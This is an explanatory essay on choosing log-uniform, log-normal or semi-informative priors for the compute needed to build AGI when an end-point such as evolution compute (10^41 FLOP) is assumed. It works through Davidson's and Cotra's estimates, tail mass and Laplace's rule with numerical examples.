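# Log-uniform and log-normal priors for technologies whose compute or time requirement has an upper limit

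## The question and the three kinds of distribution

Forecasts of a new technology often depend on its *requirement*, the amount of some input (computation, years of effort, researchers' working time) needed to build it for the first time. Nobody can measure the requirement until the technology exists, but a forecaster can put a probability distribution over it. The choice of distribution matters a good deal when the forecaster believes that one amount would be too little and a far larger amount would almost surely be enough.

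Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a computer program that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Suppose that 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic, are too few to train AGI and that 10^41 would almost surely be enough. The two levels are twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, apart. Developers now plan to go from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, an increase of three orders of magnitude. How likely is that increase to produce AGI?

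Three out of twenty is 15%. That is the correct answer if the technology is certain to arrive somewhere in the range and is equally likely to arrive in each factor of ten. A forecaster who doubts either assumption will get a different number, and so will one who has already seen several factors of ten pass without success.

The lower level is the *start-point*, below which the forecaster treats success as impossible. The upper level is the *end-point*, by which the forecaster judges success very likely. Because success by the end-point is not certain, a careful forecaster usually reserves some probability, called the *tail mass*, for requirements beyond it. The tail mass can also cover the possibility that no amount of the input would be enough.

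### Where the question comes from

The example and its two bounds come from Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the start of AI research. Each year since, this person has learned only how much effort and computation the field was using and that AGI had not yet appeared. Davidson asks what this person should believe about the arrival of AGI, and answers with a family of distributions that he calls semi-informative priors. A *prior* is the distribution a forecaster holds before taking in further evidence. These priors are "semi-informative" because they draw on common sense and the record of other ambitious research projects, but not on any detailed account of how AI works.

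For most of the report, Davidson assumes no end-point, and he lists the inability to use one among the weaknesses of his approach. He introduces one only when he turns to computation and borrows some quantities from biology. His lower limit of 10^21 FLOP is roughly the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks. His upper limit of 10^41 FLOP is an estimate, from a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, of all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Davidson concludes that his own family of distributions is unsuitable if AGI is very likely by the time developers use as much computation as evolution did. In that case he recommends a log-uniform distribution between the two limits. In the same appendix he names a log-normal distribution as another option, but says he has not modelled it.

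The recommendation is clear but short, and half of it is only a suggestion. Davidson words it slightly differently in his closing list of limitations, where he advises "a uniform or normal distribution" when there is an end-point. For computation, the two pieces of advice agree if the forecaster counts the input in orders of magnitude.

### Why count in factors of ten

Spreading probability evenly over the raw number of FLOP between 10^21 and 10^41 amounts to a very strong claim that the requirement is near the top of the range. The last order of magnitude, from 10^40 to 10^41, contains 90% of the FLOP in the range, so it receives 90% of the probability. The last two orders together receive 99%. The chance of success below 10^24 FLOP is about 10^24 divided by 10^41, or one in a hundred thousand trillion, which is far too low for a forecaster who is deeply unsure about the requirement.

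Davidson meets the same difficulty in his own framework, which treats research as a series of *trials*, each of which might succeed. If every additional fixed amount of input counts as one trial, nearly all of the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of input. When the input is growing exponentially, as computation and the number of AI researchers both were when he wrote, that range corresponds to about twenty years. He therefore defines a trial as a percentage increase in the input. For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount yet used to develop an AI system, and about 231 such increases make one order of magnitude (1.01^231 ≈ 10). The results are almost the same whether the steps are 1% increases, doublings or factors of ten, so long as the steps are fairly fine and the chance of success per step shrinks along with them.

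The logarithmic scale is still an assumption about the world. It treats the step from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP as equal to the step from 10^40 to 10^41, although the second adds 10^19 times as much computation. Davidson argues partly that research has diminishing returns, so each advance takes more research than the last, and partly that equal percentage increases seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. A simpler and probably stronger reason for using the scale is that he is uncertain about the order of magnitude itself. The scale would make little difference to someone who already knew the requirement to within a factor of two, but it matters when the bounds are twenty orders of magnitude apart.

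### Striking out what has failed

Any band of input, such as 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, has two probabilities. The *unconditional probability* is the chance, judged before any attempt, that the requirement lies in that band. The *conditional chance* is the chance of success within the band, given that every lower level has failed. The two can differ widely. A high band may have a small unconditional probability only because the technology will probably arrive at a lower level, whereas the conditional chance assumes that it hasn't. Both are degrees of belief, as Davidson stresses for his own figures, rather than objective properties of the technology.

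A row of boxes shows how to get from the first probability to the second. A prize is in one of five closed boxes, and a player opens them from left to right. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize, so each has an unconditional probability of 20%. Suppose the first two are empty. The remaining three had 60% of the original probability between them, and dividing each box's 20% by that 60% gives it a new probability of one third. Finding the first two boxes empty doesn't change how likely the other three are relative to one another.

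Suppose there is also a 20% chance, called the tail mass, that the prize is in none of the five boxes. Each box then starts with a 16% chance. After two failures, the player divides 16% by 68%, which is the 48% for the three unopened boxes plus the 20% tail mass.

| Boxes already found empty | Chance for the next box, prize certainly in the row | Chance for the next box, 20% tail mass |
|---|---|---|
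| 0 | 20% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 100% | 44% |

The tail mass lowers the chance of finding the prize in the first box only slightly, but it matters much more by the last box. The tail mass also grows with each empty box. After four, the chance that the prize is outside the row has risen from 20% to 20/36, or 56%.

In symbols, if R is the requirement and developers have reached level a without success, the chance that they succeed by a higher level b is

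P(a < R ≤ b | R > a) = P(a < R ≤ b) / P(R > a).

The same rule applies to AGI. Suppose each of the twenty orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP has a 5% chance of containing the compute requirement, and there is no chance of a higher one. If developers reach 10^24 FLOP without building AGI, three orders are ruled out and seventeen remain. The next three then have a 3/17 chance, or about 18%, of containing the requirement, compared with 15% for the first three at the start.

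The conditional chances for the separate orders lead to the same figure. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 16/17 × 15/16 × 14/15 = 14/17, and subtracting this from one gives 3/17. Adding the conditional chances of success instead gives 1/17 + 1/16 + 1/15, or 18.8%, which is slightly too high because each of the later chances applies only if the earlier orders fail.

The rule assumes that a failed level was properly searched. A player who only glanced into the second box should not rule it out entirely. Similarly, a developer's failure after spending 10^24 FLOP is weaker evidence that the requirement is higher if the program was badly designed.

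### Three ways for the conditional chance to behave

The distributions that Davidson uses or names differ most plainly in what happens to the conditional chance per order of magnitude as failures accumulate. (The unit matters. Per additional FLOP, the chance falls across nearly the whole range in all three cases, because each order contains ten times as many FLOP as the one before.)

Under a **semi-informative prior**, the conditional chance of success falls as failures accumulate. The forecaster imagines a series of trials that all have the same chance of success, but does not know what that chance is. An example that Davidson uses for a related point shows why failure lowers the estimate. A coin toss has settled whether a red button pops with probability 80% on every press or 1% on every press. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average, 40.5%. If the first press is silent,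 the 1% setting becomes much more likely than the 80% setting. The probability that the first pop comes on the second press was 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 8.5%, and the probability of a silent first press was 59.5%. Dividing the first by the second, as with the boxes, gives a 14% chance of a pop on the next press.

A semi-informative prior works in the same way, but with a range of possible settings instead of two. How fast the chance falls depends on how firmly the forecaster held the initial estimate. Davidson expresses this as a number of "virtual successes", imaginary past observations that count alongside the real ones. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of the report, an initial chance of 1 in 100 drops to 1 in 200 after 100 failed trials if there is one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 if there are ten.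 Because the chance keeps falling, the distribution has a long tail, with a good deal of probability always remaining for very large requirements. This is sensible where nothing limits how hard the problem might be. Davidson points out that a forecaster who began with an annual chance of 1 in 300 should not still hold to it after 10,000 years of failure.

Under a **log-uniform distribution** the conditional chance rises. This distribution gives every order of magnitude between the two bounds the same probability, so it works like the row of boxes, with twenty boxes instead of five. With no tail mass, the chance for the next order starts at 1/20, reaches 1/10 when ten orders are left and 1/2 when two are left, and is 1 for the last. Most of the rise comes at the very end. Each failure rules out places where the requirement could be, and the end-point fixes how many of those there are, but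 failure no longer gives any evidence about how hard each step is. Tail mass makes the final rise smaller, as it did in the right-hand column of the table.

Under a **log-normal distribution**, the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve. The conditional chance also rises, but gradually and with no abrupt change at the end-point. With bounds of 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, a forecaster might centre the curve near 10^31, which makes the middle orders of magnitude the most likely and those close to either bound much less likely. The first few orders above the start-point then have a lower chance than under the log-uniform. Some probability also lies beyond any chosen end-point, although it shrinks very quickly.

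Davidson objects to a normal distribution over the time until AGI for this reason. Under such a distribution, each further year of failure eventually makes the forecaster more confident that AGI will arrive the next year, which he finds unreasonable after 500 years of sustained, fruitless effort. He is more open to a log-normal over computation or researcher-years, but only if there is an end-point to justify a tail that thins out so fast.

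## Deciding whether there is an end-point

A log-uniform or log-normal prior is only as good as the forecaster's reason for believing in an end-point. That reason has to come from evidence about the technology, not from a number that feels large enough.

Davidson would use a semi-informative prior for a project when the evidence suggests neither a particular duration nor a maximum, and the forecaster is very unsure how hard the project is. Research at the frontier of science often meets these conditions, because it usually has no close precedent to show how long the work should take and nobody knows how much progress the goal requires. Some political questions might also qualify, such as when the United States will stop being the strongest power.

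A long-tailed prior is unsuitable for the next British general election, because the election is certain to happen by a deadline. The prior would leave some probability on later dates, however the forecaster adjusted it.

A project with many close precedents fails the conditions for another reason. Suppose a builder has built forty similar houses, each in seven to ten months. The forecaster should use that record because it suggests a specific duration for the next house. A log-uniform prior between one day and ten months would respect the upper limit but put most of its probability on the first month, even though none of the forty houses was finished that quickly.

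A semi-informative prior may not be useful even where it applies. Davidson points out that nobody needs a prior for the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date. A prior is also of little use where progress is steady and easy to measure, as it was for the number of transistors on a chip, because a forecaster can extend the trend. AGI has no agreed measure of progress, so a forecaster who wants a bound on its requirement has to get it from something other than a trend.

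### Hard and soft end-points

An end-point can be a date or an amount of some input, but how much confidence the evidence supports in it matters more than which of the two it is.

At a *hard* end-point, success is certain, so the right tail mass is zero. For example, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, so anyone who tries each of them properly will open it by the thousandth attempt. Technologies rarely have hard end-points, because there is rarely a complete list of candidates that is sure to include one that works.

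A *soft* end-point is a level of compute or time by which success is very likely. The usual evidence for one is a process that has already produced the result using a known amount. If developers can repeat the process, they need no more than it used, and they may find one that needs less. They may not be able to repeat it, so the prior should keep some probability above the end-point.

An end-point has to come from a limit on the difficulty of the problem, such as the number of combinations for the lock. A physical limit on the energy or computation available to developers doesn't provide one, because they could reach that limit without succeeding. If nobody could ever perform more than 10^50 FLOP, AGI might still need 10^55, and then nobody would build it.

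Some comparisons support only a median, an amount that the requirement is as likely to exceed as not. In one of his models, Davidson gives AGI a 50% chance by the time developers have used as much computation as was done over evolution, 10^41 FLOP. His log-uniform model uses the same amount as a level by which AGI is very likely. A forecaster who holds the 50% view doesn't have an end-point.

### Where 10^41 FLOP comes from

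Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The largest is evolution compute, the total that Davidson borrowed for his upper limit, and she reached it by multiplying three rough figures:

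10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The first figure is the time since animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years. The other two are for nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second.

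Cotra bases the total on nematodes, treating the average ancestor as something like one. Together, 10^21 nematodes would perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, while today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 each, perform about 7 × 10^24. Humans have also been this numerous for only a tiny part of evolutionary history. Cotra adds that she did not investigate these figures very thoroughly.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reached a similar total by a different method. They converted the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the rate a human body achieves, and got about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Using the brain's energy consumption instead of the whole body's gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP. They regard both figures as generous because they expect the average organism to compute less efficiently than a human.

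They adapted the method from the forecaster Ege Erdil, who had reached a much higher figure, 10^45 FLOP. Erdil started from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At that theoretical minimum, Earth's yearly energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules would be enough for roughly 10^47 erasures. He then subtracted between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems use far more energy than the minimum, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and Earth is much warmer than the temperature in his first calculation. This left between 10^43 and 10^46 FLOP over a billion years.

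Cotra's figure and the lower re-estimate differ by a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is close for a range spanning twenty orders of magnitude. This agreement gives some reassurance about the estimated amount of computation in nervous systems, but not about whether that is all the computation a developer would need.

### Could developers repeat the search?

Cotra has some good reasons to think developers could do at least as well as evolution. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival and reproduction were also very noisy tests of intelligence, since a clever animal could easily die in a flood. A designer could run smaller populations and test directly for the abilities that matter.

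She also compares evolution with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which evolution used in about a hundredth of a second, by her estimate of 10^25 FLOP per second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. The comparison is suggestive, but StarCraft is a narrow test. It shows that people can train some abilities with far less compute than evolution used, but not whether general intelligence is one of them.

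Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the compute evolution used from the compute people would need to get the same result with their own tools, a difference that matters a good deal for the bound. They summarise a review by Jennifer Lin, who lists three things that a rerun of evolution would need besides simulated neurons: a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies through which the brains could sense and act.

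The range of designs may be the hardest of these to supply. Brains have intricate wiring that changes during an animal's life, and Lin doubts that researchers know how to specify the space of designs that evolution explored. If they can't, 10^41 FLOP is the compute requirement of a procedure that nobody can write down. In principle, the compute needed to test every design in the space would set an upper limit, but nobody can calculate that amount without a definition of the space.

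### Paying for the environment

Evolution took place in an existing environment, but a developer might have to simulate one. Rivers, weather, predators and food all affected which animals survived, and Cotra's total includes none of the computation needed to simulate them.

Estimates of the compute needed to simulate the environment vary enormously. Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations for comparison, the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a model of Earth's atmosphere, which needs about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such hardware for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. The blogger "meanderingmoose" proposed simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, and estimated that this would take 10^60 FLOP.

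Neither extreme is convincing. The high estimate uses a figure of one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too low, and an unexplained factor of a million for other organisms and their surroundings. It also includes every atom in every human body, most of which probably made no difference to the evolution of intelligence.

The low estimates have the opposite problem, because they cover the compute for only one simulated world, which has to hold 10^21 animals. Divided among that many animals, the Minecraft hardware provides 5 × 10^-10 FLOP per second for each, or about one operation every sixty years, which is too slow to simulate a world where any animal could find food or escape a predator.

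It is more helpful to estimate how much compute each animal's environment needs. Cotra allows 10^4 FLOP per second for each nervous system, so her total would double if simulating the surroundings needed another 10^4 per animal. At 10^6 per animal, the total would be about 10^43 FLOP, and with a separate machine running Minecraft for every worm, it would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. A developer could greatly reduce the compute by using far fewer animals, or by simulating in detail only what an animal can sense. Still, the environment could plausibly add several orders of magnitude, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many.

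### Was human evolution a rare accident?

Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one in a billion suitable planets. Everyone who wonders how likely it was to evolve will still live on a planet where it did. The fact that it evolved on Earth is therefore only weak evidence that it would evolve again, and the resources evolution used here may be far less than a repeat would typically take.

This is the *observer-selection* objection. The worry is that human evolution included one or more "hard steps", changes so improbable that they would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. A developer who reran the process for the same length of time would then almost certainly fail. Ahuja and Schmidt refer readers to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* for a fuller treatment.

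Erdil estimated the correction with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, whose middle scenario has about six hard steps and one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets. One long run would need far less computation than 10^20 reruns, which at 10^41 FLOP each would take 10^61 FLOP. When a history has to pass through n very unlikely steps in order, its chance of finishing rises roughly with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a run ten times as long is about a million times as likely to succeed, so making up a factor of 10^20 would take only 20/6, or about 3.3, extra orders of magnitude of time and computation. With three steps it would take 6.7, and with twelve only 1.7. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the bound between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

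He also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, so the most recent should have come about 300 million years ago. The abilities that set humans apart appeared within the last ten million years or so, which is too quick for a hard step. This is a fair point about the last stage of human evolution, but a rerun that began with the first neurons would still have to get past the hard step of about 300 million years ago. The argument justifies making no correction only if that step had nothing to do with intelligence, or if developers already know how to skip it. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that all of these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

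### If better algorithms change everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, would discard biological anchors. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, he argues that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that the algorithms behind transformative AI will look nothing like today's. Extra computation would never have let ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, do what GPT-3 did in 2020. Yudkowsky expects such breakthroughs to bring transformative AI much sooner than Cotra's method suggests.

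This is a serious objection to using evolution compute as an estimate of what AGI will probably need, but a much weaker objection to using it as an upper limit. The compute needed by one workable method is an upper limit on the compute needed by the most efficient method, even if the two have little in common. If an unforeseen algorithm can produce AGI with 10^26 FLOP, then the requirement is below 10^41, as someone who believes in the end-point would expect.

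The ELIZA example does show that the bound is conditional, though. Evolution compute is an upper limit on what the most efficient method needs, and developers may be using a different method. Neural networks of the kind common in 2020 might stop improving long before 10^41 FLOP, and a company that used the whole amount on them could fail. The end-point applies only if developers would have found a method at least as good as an evolutionary search by then.

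Ahuja and Schmidt cite a reply from Shulman and another commentator, who argue that researchers tend to find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after it becomes available. Lin is less confident and can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking well over thirty years. Such a delay would matter a lot for forecasts of the date, and failed runs would be weaker evidence until the breakthroughs came.

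### The start-point

The lower bound in the running example comes from a much simpler argument. Davidson supposes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults. Joe Carlsmith, another colleague at Open Philanthropy, gives a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain's computing power. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so the total is about 10^21 FLOP. Davidson calls this the "brain debugging" hypothesis and says that he doesn't literally believe it.

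The start-point could be too high or too low. An AGI might need less computing power than a brain, as a calculator does for arithmetic. Cotra thinks it quite unlikely that a transformative system could run on only 10^12 FLOP per second, but if one could, two weeks of operation would take 10^18 FLOP. On the other hand, training a system may take more computation than running it. Running a human brain from birth to about age thirty would take around 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times the start-point, and that leaves out the good deal a baby inherits from evolution.

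Cotra bases her own lower limit on AlphaStar, which used about 10^23 FLOP. She reasons that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative system, so she reduces the probability below that level to roughly zero. She reduces it by less and less between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, because companies could have afforded runs of that size but had not yet tried them.

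Her limit makes better use of the evidence, but it already takes past failures into account. A forecaster who starts at 10^23 for this reason would count the failures below 10^23 twice if they also updated on them. Starting at 10^21 and ruling out the failed levels avoids this double-counting. It is also safer, because later failures will correct a start-point that is too low, whereas one that is too high gives some possible requirements a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

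### Turning doubt into tail mass

Published estimates of the tail mass are fairly close. Davidson assigns 20% to requirements above evolution compute. Cotra gives about a 10% chance that training a transformative system with 2020 algorithms would take more compute than her evolution hypothesis predicts. She thinks 25% would be defensible but can't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

Three considerations suggest that the tail mass above 10^41 should be higher than her 10%. First, she gives another 10% to her evolution hypothesis, a wide distribution with its median at 10^41. Half of that weight lies above 10^41, which brings the total to at least 15%. Second, she assumes that developers have whatever data and environments they need, so her figure leaves out the doubts about simulating an environment. Third, AGI, on Davidson's definition, may be harder to build than software that transforms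 the economy. Better algorithms than those of 2020 would be a reason to lower the tail mass.

A forecaster who prefers to work out a figure should remember that doubts about repeating evolution are not, by themselves, doubts that AGI will arrive by 10^41 FLOP. Developers may never need to repeat evolution. The requirement exceeds the end-point only if every cheaper method fails and an evolutionary search also fails at that price. So

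tail mass = (1 − c) × (1 − e),

where c is the chance that some cheaper method works, and e is the chance that an evolutionary search would succeed within 10^41 FLOP if nothing cheaper did.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that developers could set up the search, a 50% chance that the environment wouldn't push the cost over the limit, and a 70% chance that human evolution wasn't too lucky to repeat, with each chance assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying them gives e = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%. Cotra puts about 80% on the hypotheses that are cheaper than evolution, and using that as a rough value for c gives a tail mass of 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. She can also see how someone might put that chance nearer to one third. With the same e, the tail mass would then be 50%.

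| Chance that a cheaper method works (c) | Tail mass if e = 25% | Tail mass if e = 50% | Tail mass if e = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 13% |
| 33% | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Confidence in the end-point therefore depends at least as much on the prospects of ordinary AI research as on the evolutionary argument. Someone who expects researchers to find methods that need less compute can doubt almost everything about that argument and still assign little probability to requirements above 10^41. For someone pessimistic about finding such methods, the same doubts make 10^41 a median rather than an upper limit, which removes the case for a log-uniform prior.

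The tail mass has to include the probability that no amount of computation would be enough, so it cannot consistently be smaller than the forecaster's own figure for that probability. Davidson gives this possibility a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most conservative one.

The forecaster should also decide whether each doubt belongs in the tail mass or in the end-point. If a doubt has a definite size, such as an environment that multiplies the requirement by 10^4, the forecaster can raise the end-point to 10^45, which spreads the remaining probability more thinly over the range. Doubts without a definite size, such as whether anyone could specify the search at all, can only go into the tail. Raising the end-point and adding tail mass for the same doubt would count it twice.

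## What goes wrong when a long-tailed prior is given an end-point

A forecaster who has chosen a start-point, an end-point and a tail mass can easily find a semi-informative prior that fits all three. But the more confident the forecaster is that the end-point would be enough, the more probability this prior puts just above the start-point. Some short algebra, starting from the sunrise problem, explains why.

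### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise, and started by treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), known as the *rule of succession*. Simple counting gives N/N, or certainty, which is far too confident after three sunrises. It matches Laplace's answer if the observer adds two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

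For a technology that nobody has built, every trial so far is a failure, and the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Davidson tries this rule on AGI first, with calendar years as trials and 1956 as the start. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance that all of the next sixteen years would fail was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

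because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He rejects this answer because the rule, applied in 1956, gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

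His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the imaginary observations. With a virtual successes and b virtual failures, the chance of success on the next trial after n real failures is

a/(a + b + n).

Before any observed failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is a/(a + b), the *first-trial probability*. The forecaster also has to choose what counts as a trial and when to start counting failures, which Davidson calls the *regime start-time*. For compute, the start-point sets where the counting begins.

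A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and some critics object that a single probability hides the difference. In this framework, the difference appears once the tosses begin. After ten tails in a row, the chance of heads falls to 1/12 for someone who starts with one virtual head and one virtual tail, but stays very close to 50% for someone who starts with a million of each.

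The first-trial probability matters most to the results, and Davidson bases it on the record of comparable efforts. He lists eleven major advances in science and technology, for example, with a median completion time of 75 years. For calendar years he favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. (Epoch AI's explainer gives 4% as his best guess, but 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from a first-trial probability of 1/300.)

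### The case of one virtual success

Davidson uses one virtual success for most of his calculations, which makes the algebra simple. If the earlier trials have failed, trial number j also fails with probability (b + j − 1)/(b + j). The chance that all of the first n trials fail is therefore

b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × … × (b + n − 1)/(b + n) = b/(b + n).

This equals one half when n = b, so the number of virtual failures is also the median number of trials until success. The rule for striking out failed levels then gives the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures:

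m/(b + n + m).

A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to 299 virtual failures. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure.

The formula also removes the problem with units, because switching from years to months multiplies b, n and m by twelve and leaves the fraction unchanged. For compute, b can therefore be measured in orders of magnitude, which are easier to read than 1% increases.

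### Twenty orders of magnitude

Davidson shows the problem with an example in an appendix to his Open Philanthropy report. A forecaster knows that AGI will take more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90% confident that it will take no more than 10^40. Each order of magnitude is one trial, and there is one virtual success. Both bounds are one order of magnitude lower than in the running example, so the range is equally wide.

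The chance that all twenty trials fail must be 10%, so b/(b + 20) = 0.1 and b is about 2.2. Half of the probability lies below 10^22.2 FLOP, and three quarters lies below 10^26.7, since the chance that every trial has failed falls to one quarter after 3b trials. The first order of magnitude has a 31% chance of containing the requirement, and the last has about 0.5%. Spreading the same 90% evenly would give each order of magnitude 4.5%.

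The imbalance gets worse as confidence in success by the end-point rises. The median, b, is the distance to the end-point multiplied by the odds against success by then. At 90% confidence those odds are 1 to 9, so the median lies one ninth of the way along the range. At 95% it lies one nineteenth of the way.

| Confidence in success by 10^40 FLOP | b, in orders of magnitude | Chance in the first order | Half the probability lies below | Three quarters lies below |
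|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5% | 10^40 | 10^80 |
| 80% | 5 | 17% | 10^25 | 10^35 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 31% | 10^22.2 | 10^26.7 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 49% | 10^21.1 | 10^23.2 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 83% | 10^20.2 | 10^20.6 |

Some of Davidson's figures need correcting, although his conclusion stands. For 90% confidence, he says that AGI is more than 50% likely by 10^23 FLOP and more than 75% likely by 10^29. Both statements are true, but the probability passes 75% before 10^27. For 95% confidence, he says more than 50% by 10^21 and more than 75% by 10^23, but the formula gives 48.7% and 74.0%. Using smaller trials wouldn't explain the difference, because the formula gives the same result for trials of any size.

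He also says that going from 90% to 95% confidence more than doubles the chance that the first trial succeeds. In his example, where each trial is an order of magnitude, the chance rises from 31% to 49%, a factor of 1.6. But his claim holds for very small trials. If each one is a 1% increase in compute, the chance rises from about 0.19% to 0.41%, a factor of 2.1.

The same formula gives the chance that going from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP produces AGI when 10^41 is the end-point. With a 20% tail mass, the chance is 3/(5 + 3), or 38%. With 10% it is 57%, and with 5% it is 74%. An even spread would give between 12% and 14% in all three cases. If 10^41 is only a median, as in Davidson's "evolutionary anchor" model, b is 20 and the chance is 3/23, or 13%, which is much more sensible.

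### Why confidence in the far bound raises the near chances

The cause is the family's assumption that every order of magnitude has the same unknown chance of success. If that chance is 1%, all twenty orders fail with probability 82%, and if it is 5%, with probability 36%. A forecaster who gives twenty failures a probability of only 10% must therefore put little weight on chances this low. With b at 2.2, the probability that the chance per order is below 5% is only 11%.

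A higher chance of success per order of magnitude makes early success more likely. If the chance is 30% per order, the chance of success within the first three orders is 66%. The model cannot represent a belief that success is likely by the twentieth order but unlikely in the first few.

The argument from evolution supports the belief that a method using a very large amount of compute would produce AGI, but it gives no reason to expect AGI at 10^22 FLOP. Under the semi-informative prior, confidence in that method counts as evidence that AGI is easy, which raises the probability of AGI at every level of compute, especially the lowest ones.

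At 90% confidence, the prior leaves about a 2% chance, b/(b + 100), that AGI needs more than 10^120 FLOP. This long tail is another reason the distribution must fall steeply at the start, since only 10% of the total probability can lie beyond 10^40 FLOP.

Changing the number of virtual successes doesn't solve this. As the trials become very small, the chance of no success after x orders of magnitude approaches

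(B/(B + x))^a,

where B is the number of virtual failures measured in orders of magnitude. Statisticians call this the Lomax distribution. Davidson lists it among the distributions that he doubts his framework can approximate, but it is what his framework becomes when the trials are small enough.

At 90% confidence, half a virtual success puts the median only 0.6 orders of magnitude above the start, worse than the 2.2 orders for one virtual success. Two virtual successes put it at 3.8 orders and ten at 5.5. As the number of virtual successes grows without limit, the chance per order approaches a constant 11% and the median approaches its upper limit of 6.0 orders above the start, or 10^26 FLOP.

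The limit applies to any prior whose conditional chance of success per order of magnitude never rises, whether or not it belongs to Davidson's family. Under such a prior, the probability of failing throughout the ten orders below 10^30 is no higher than the probability of failing throughout the ten above it, given that the first ten have failed. These two probabilities multiply to 10%, so the first is at most the square root of 0.1, or about 32%. At least 68% of the probability must therefore lie below 10^30, the midpoint of the range. A forecaster who thinks that is too much needs a prior under which the conditional chance rises.

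### The same formula in calendar years

The formula works much better when a trial is a year, giving probabilities that a forecaster could reasonably believe. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that AGI will take no more than 1,000 years of research. Then b is 111, the chance of success in the first year is 0.9%, and the chance in the first decade is 8%. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 is 16/(111 + 64 + 16), or 8.4%.

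Writing the chance of failure as 1/(1 + n/b) shows why, because this is the formula for a *log-logistic distribution*. The logarithm of the requirement follows a logistic distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve much like the normal but with heavier tails. Half of the probability lies between b/3 and 3b, and 80% between b/9 and 9b. A log-normal with the same quartiles is very similar except far from the median.

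| Probability of success by this level | Log-logistic | Log-normal with the same quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | b | b |
| 75% | 3b | 3b |
| 90% | 9b | 8.1b |
| 99% | 99b | 44b |
| 99.9% | 999b | 154b |

For the sixteen years after 64 failures, this log-normal gives 8.3%, almost the same as the log-logistic. (It reaches 90% at about 900 years instead of 1,000.)

With one virtual success, the forecaster can move the bell but can't change its width. Its middle 80% always covers a factor of 81 in the number of trials, or about 1.9 orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable amount of uncertainty about how many years a hard research problem will take.

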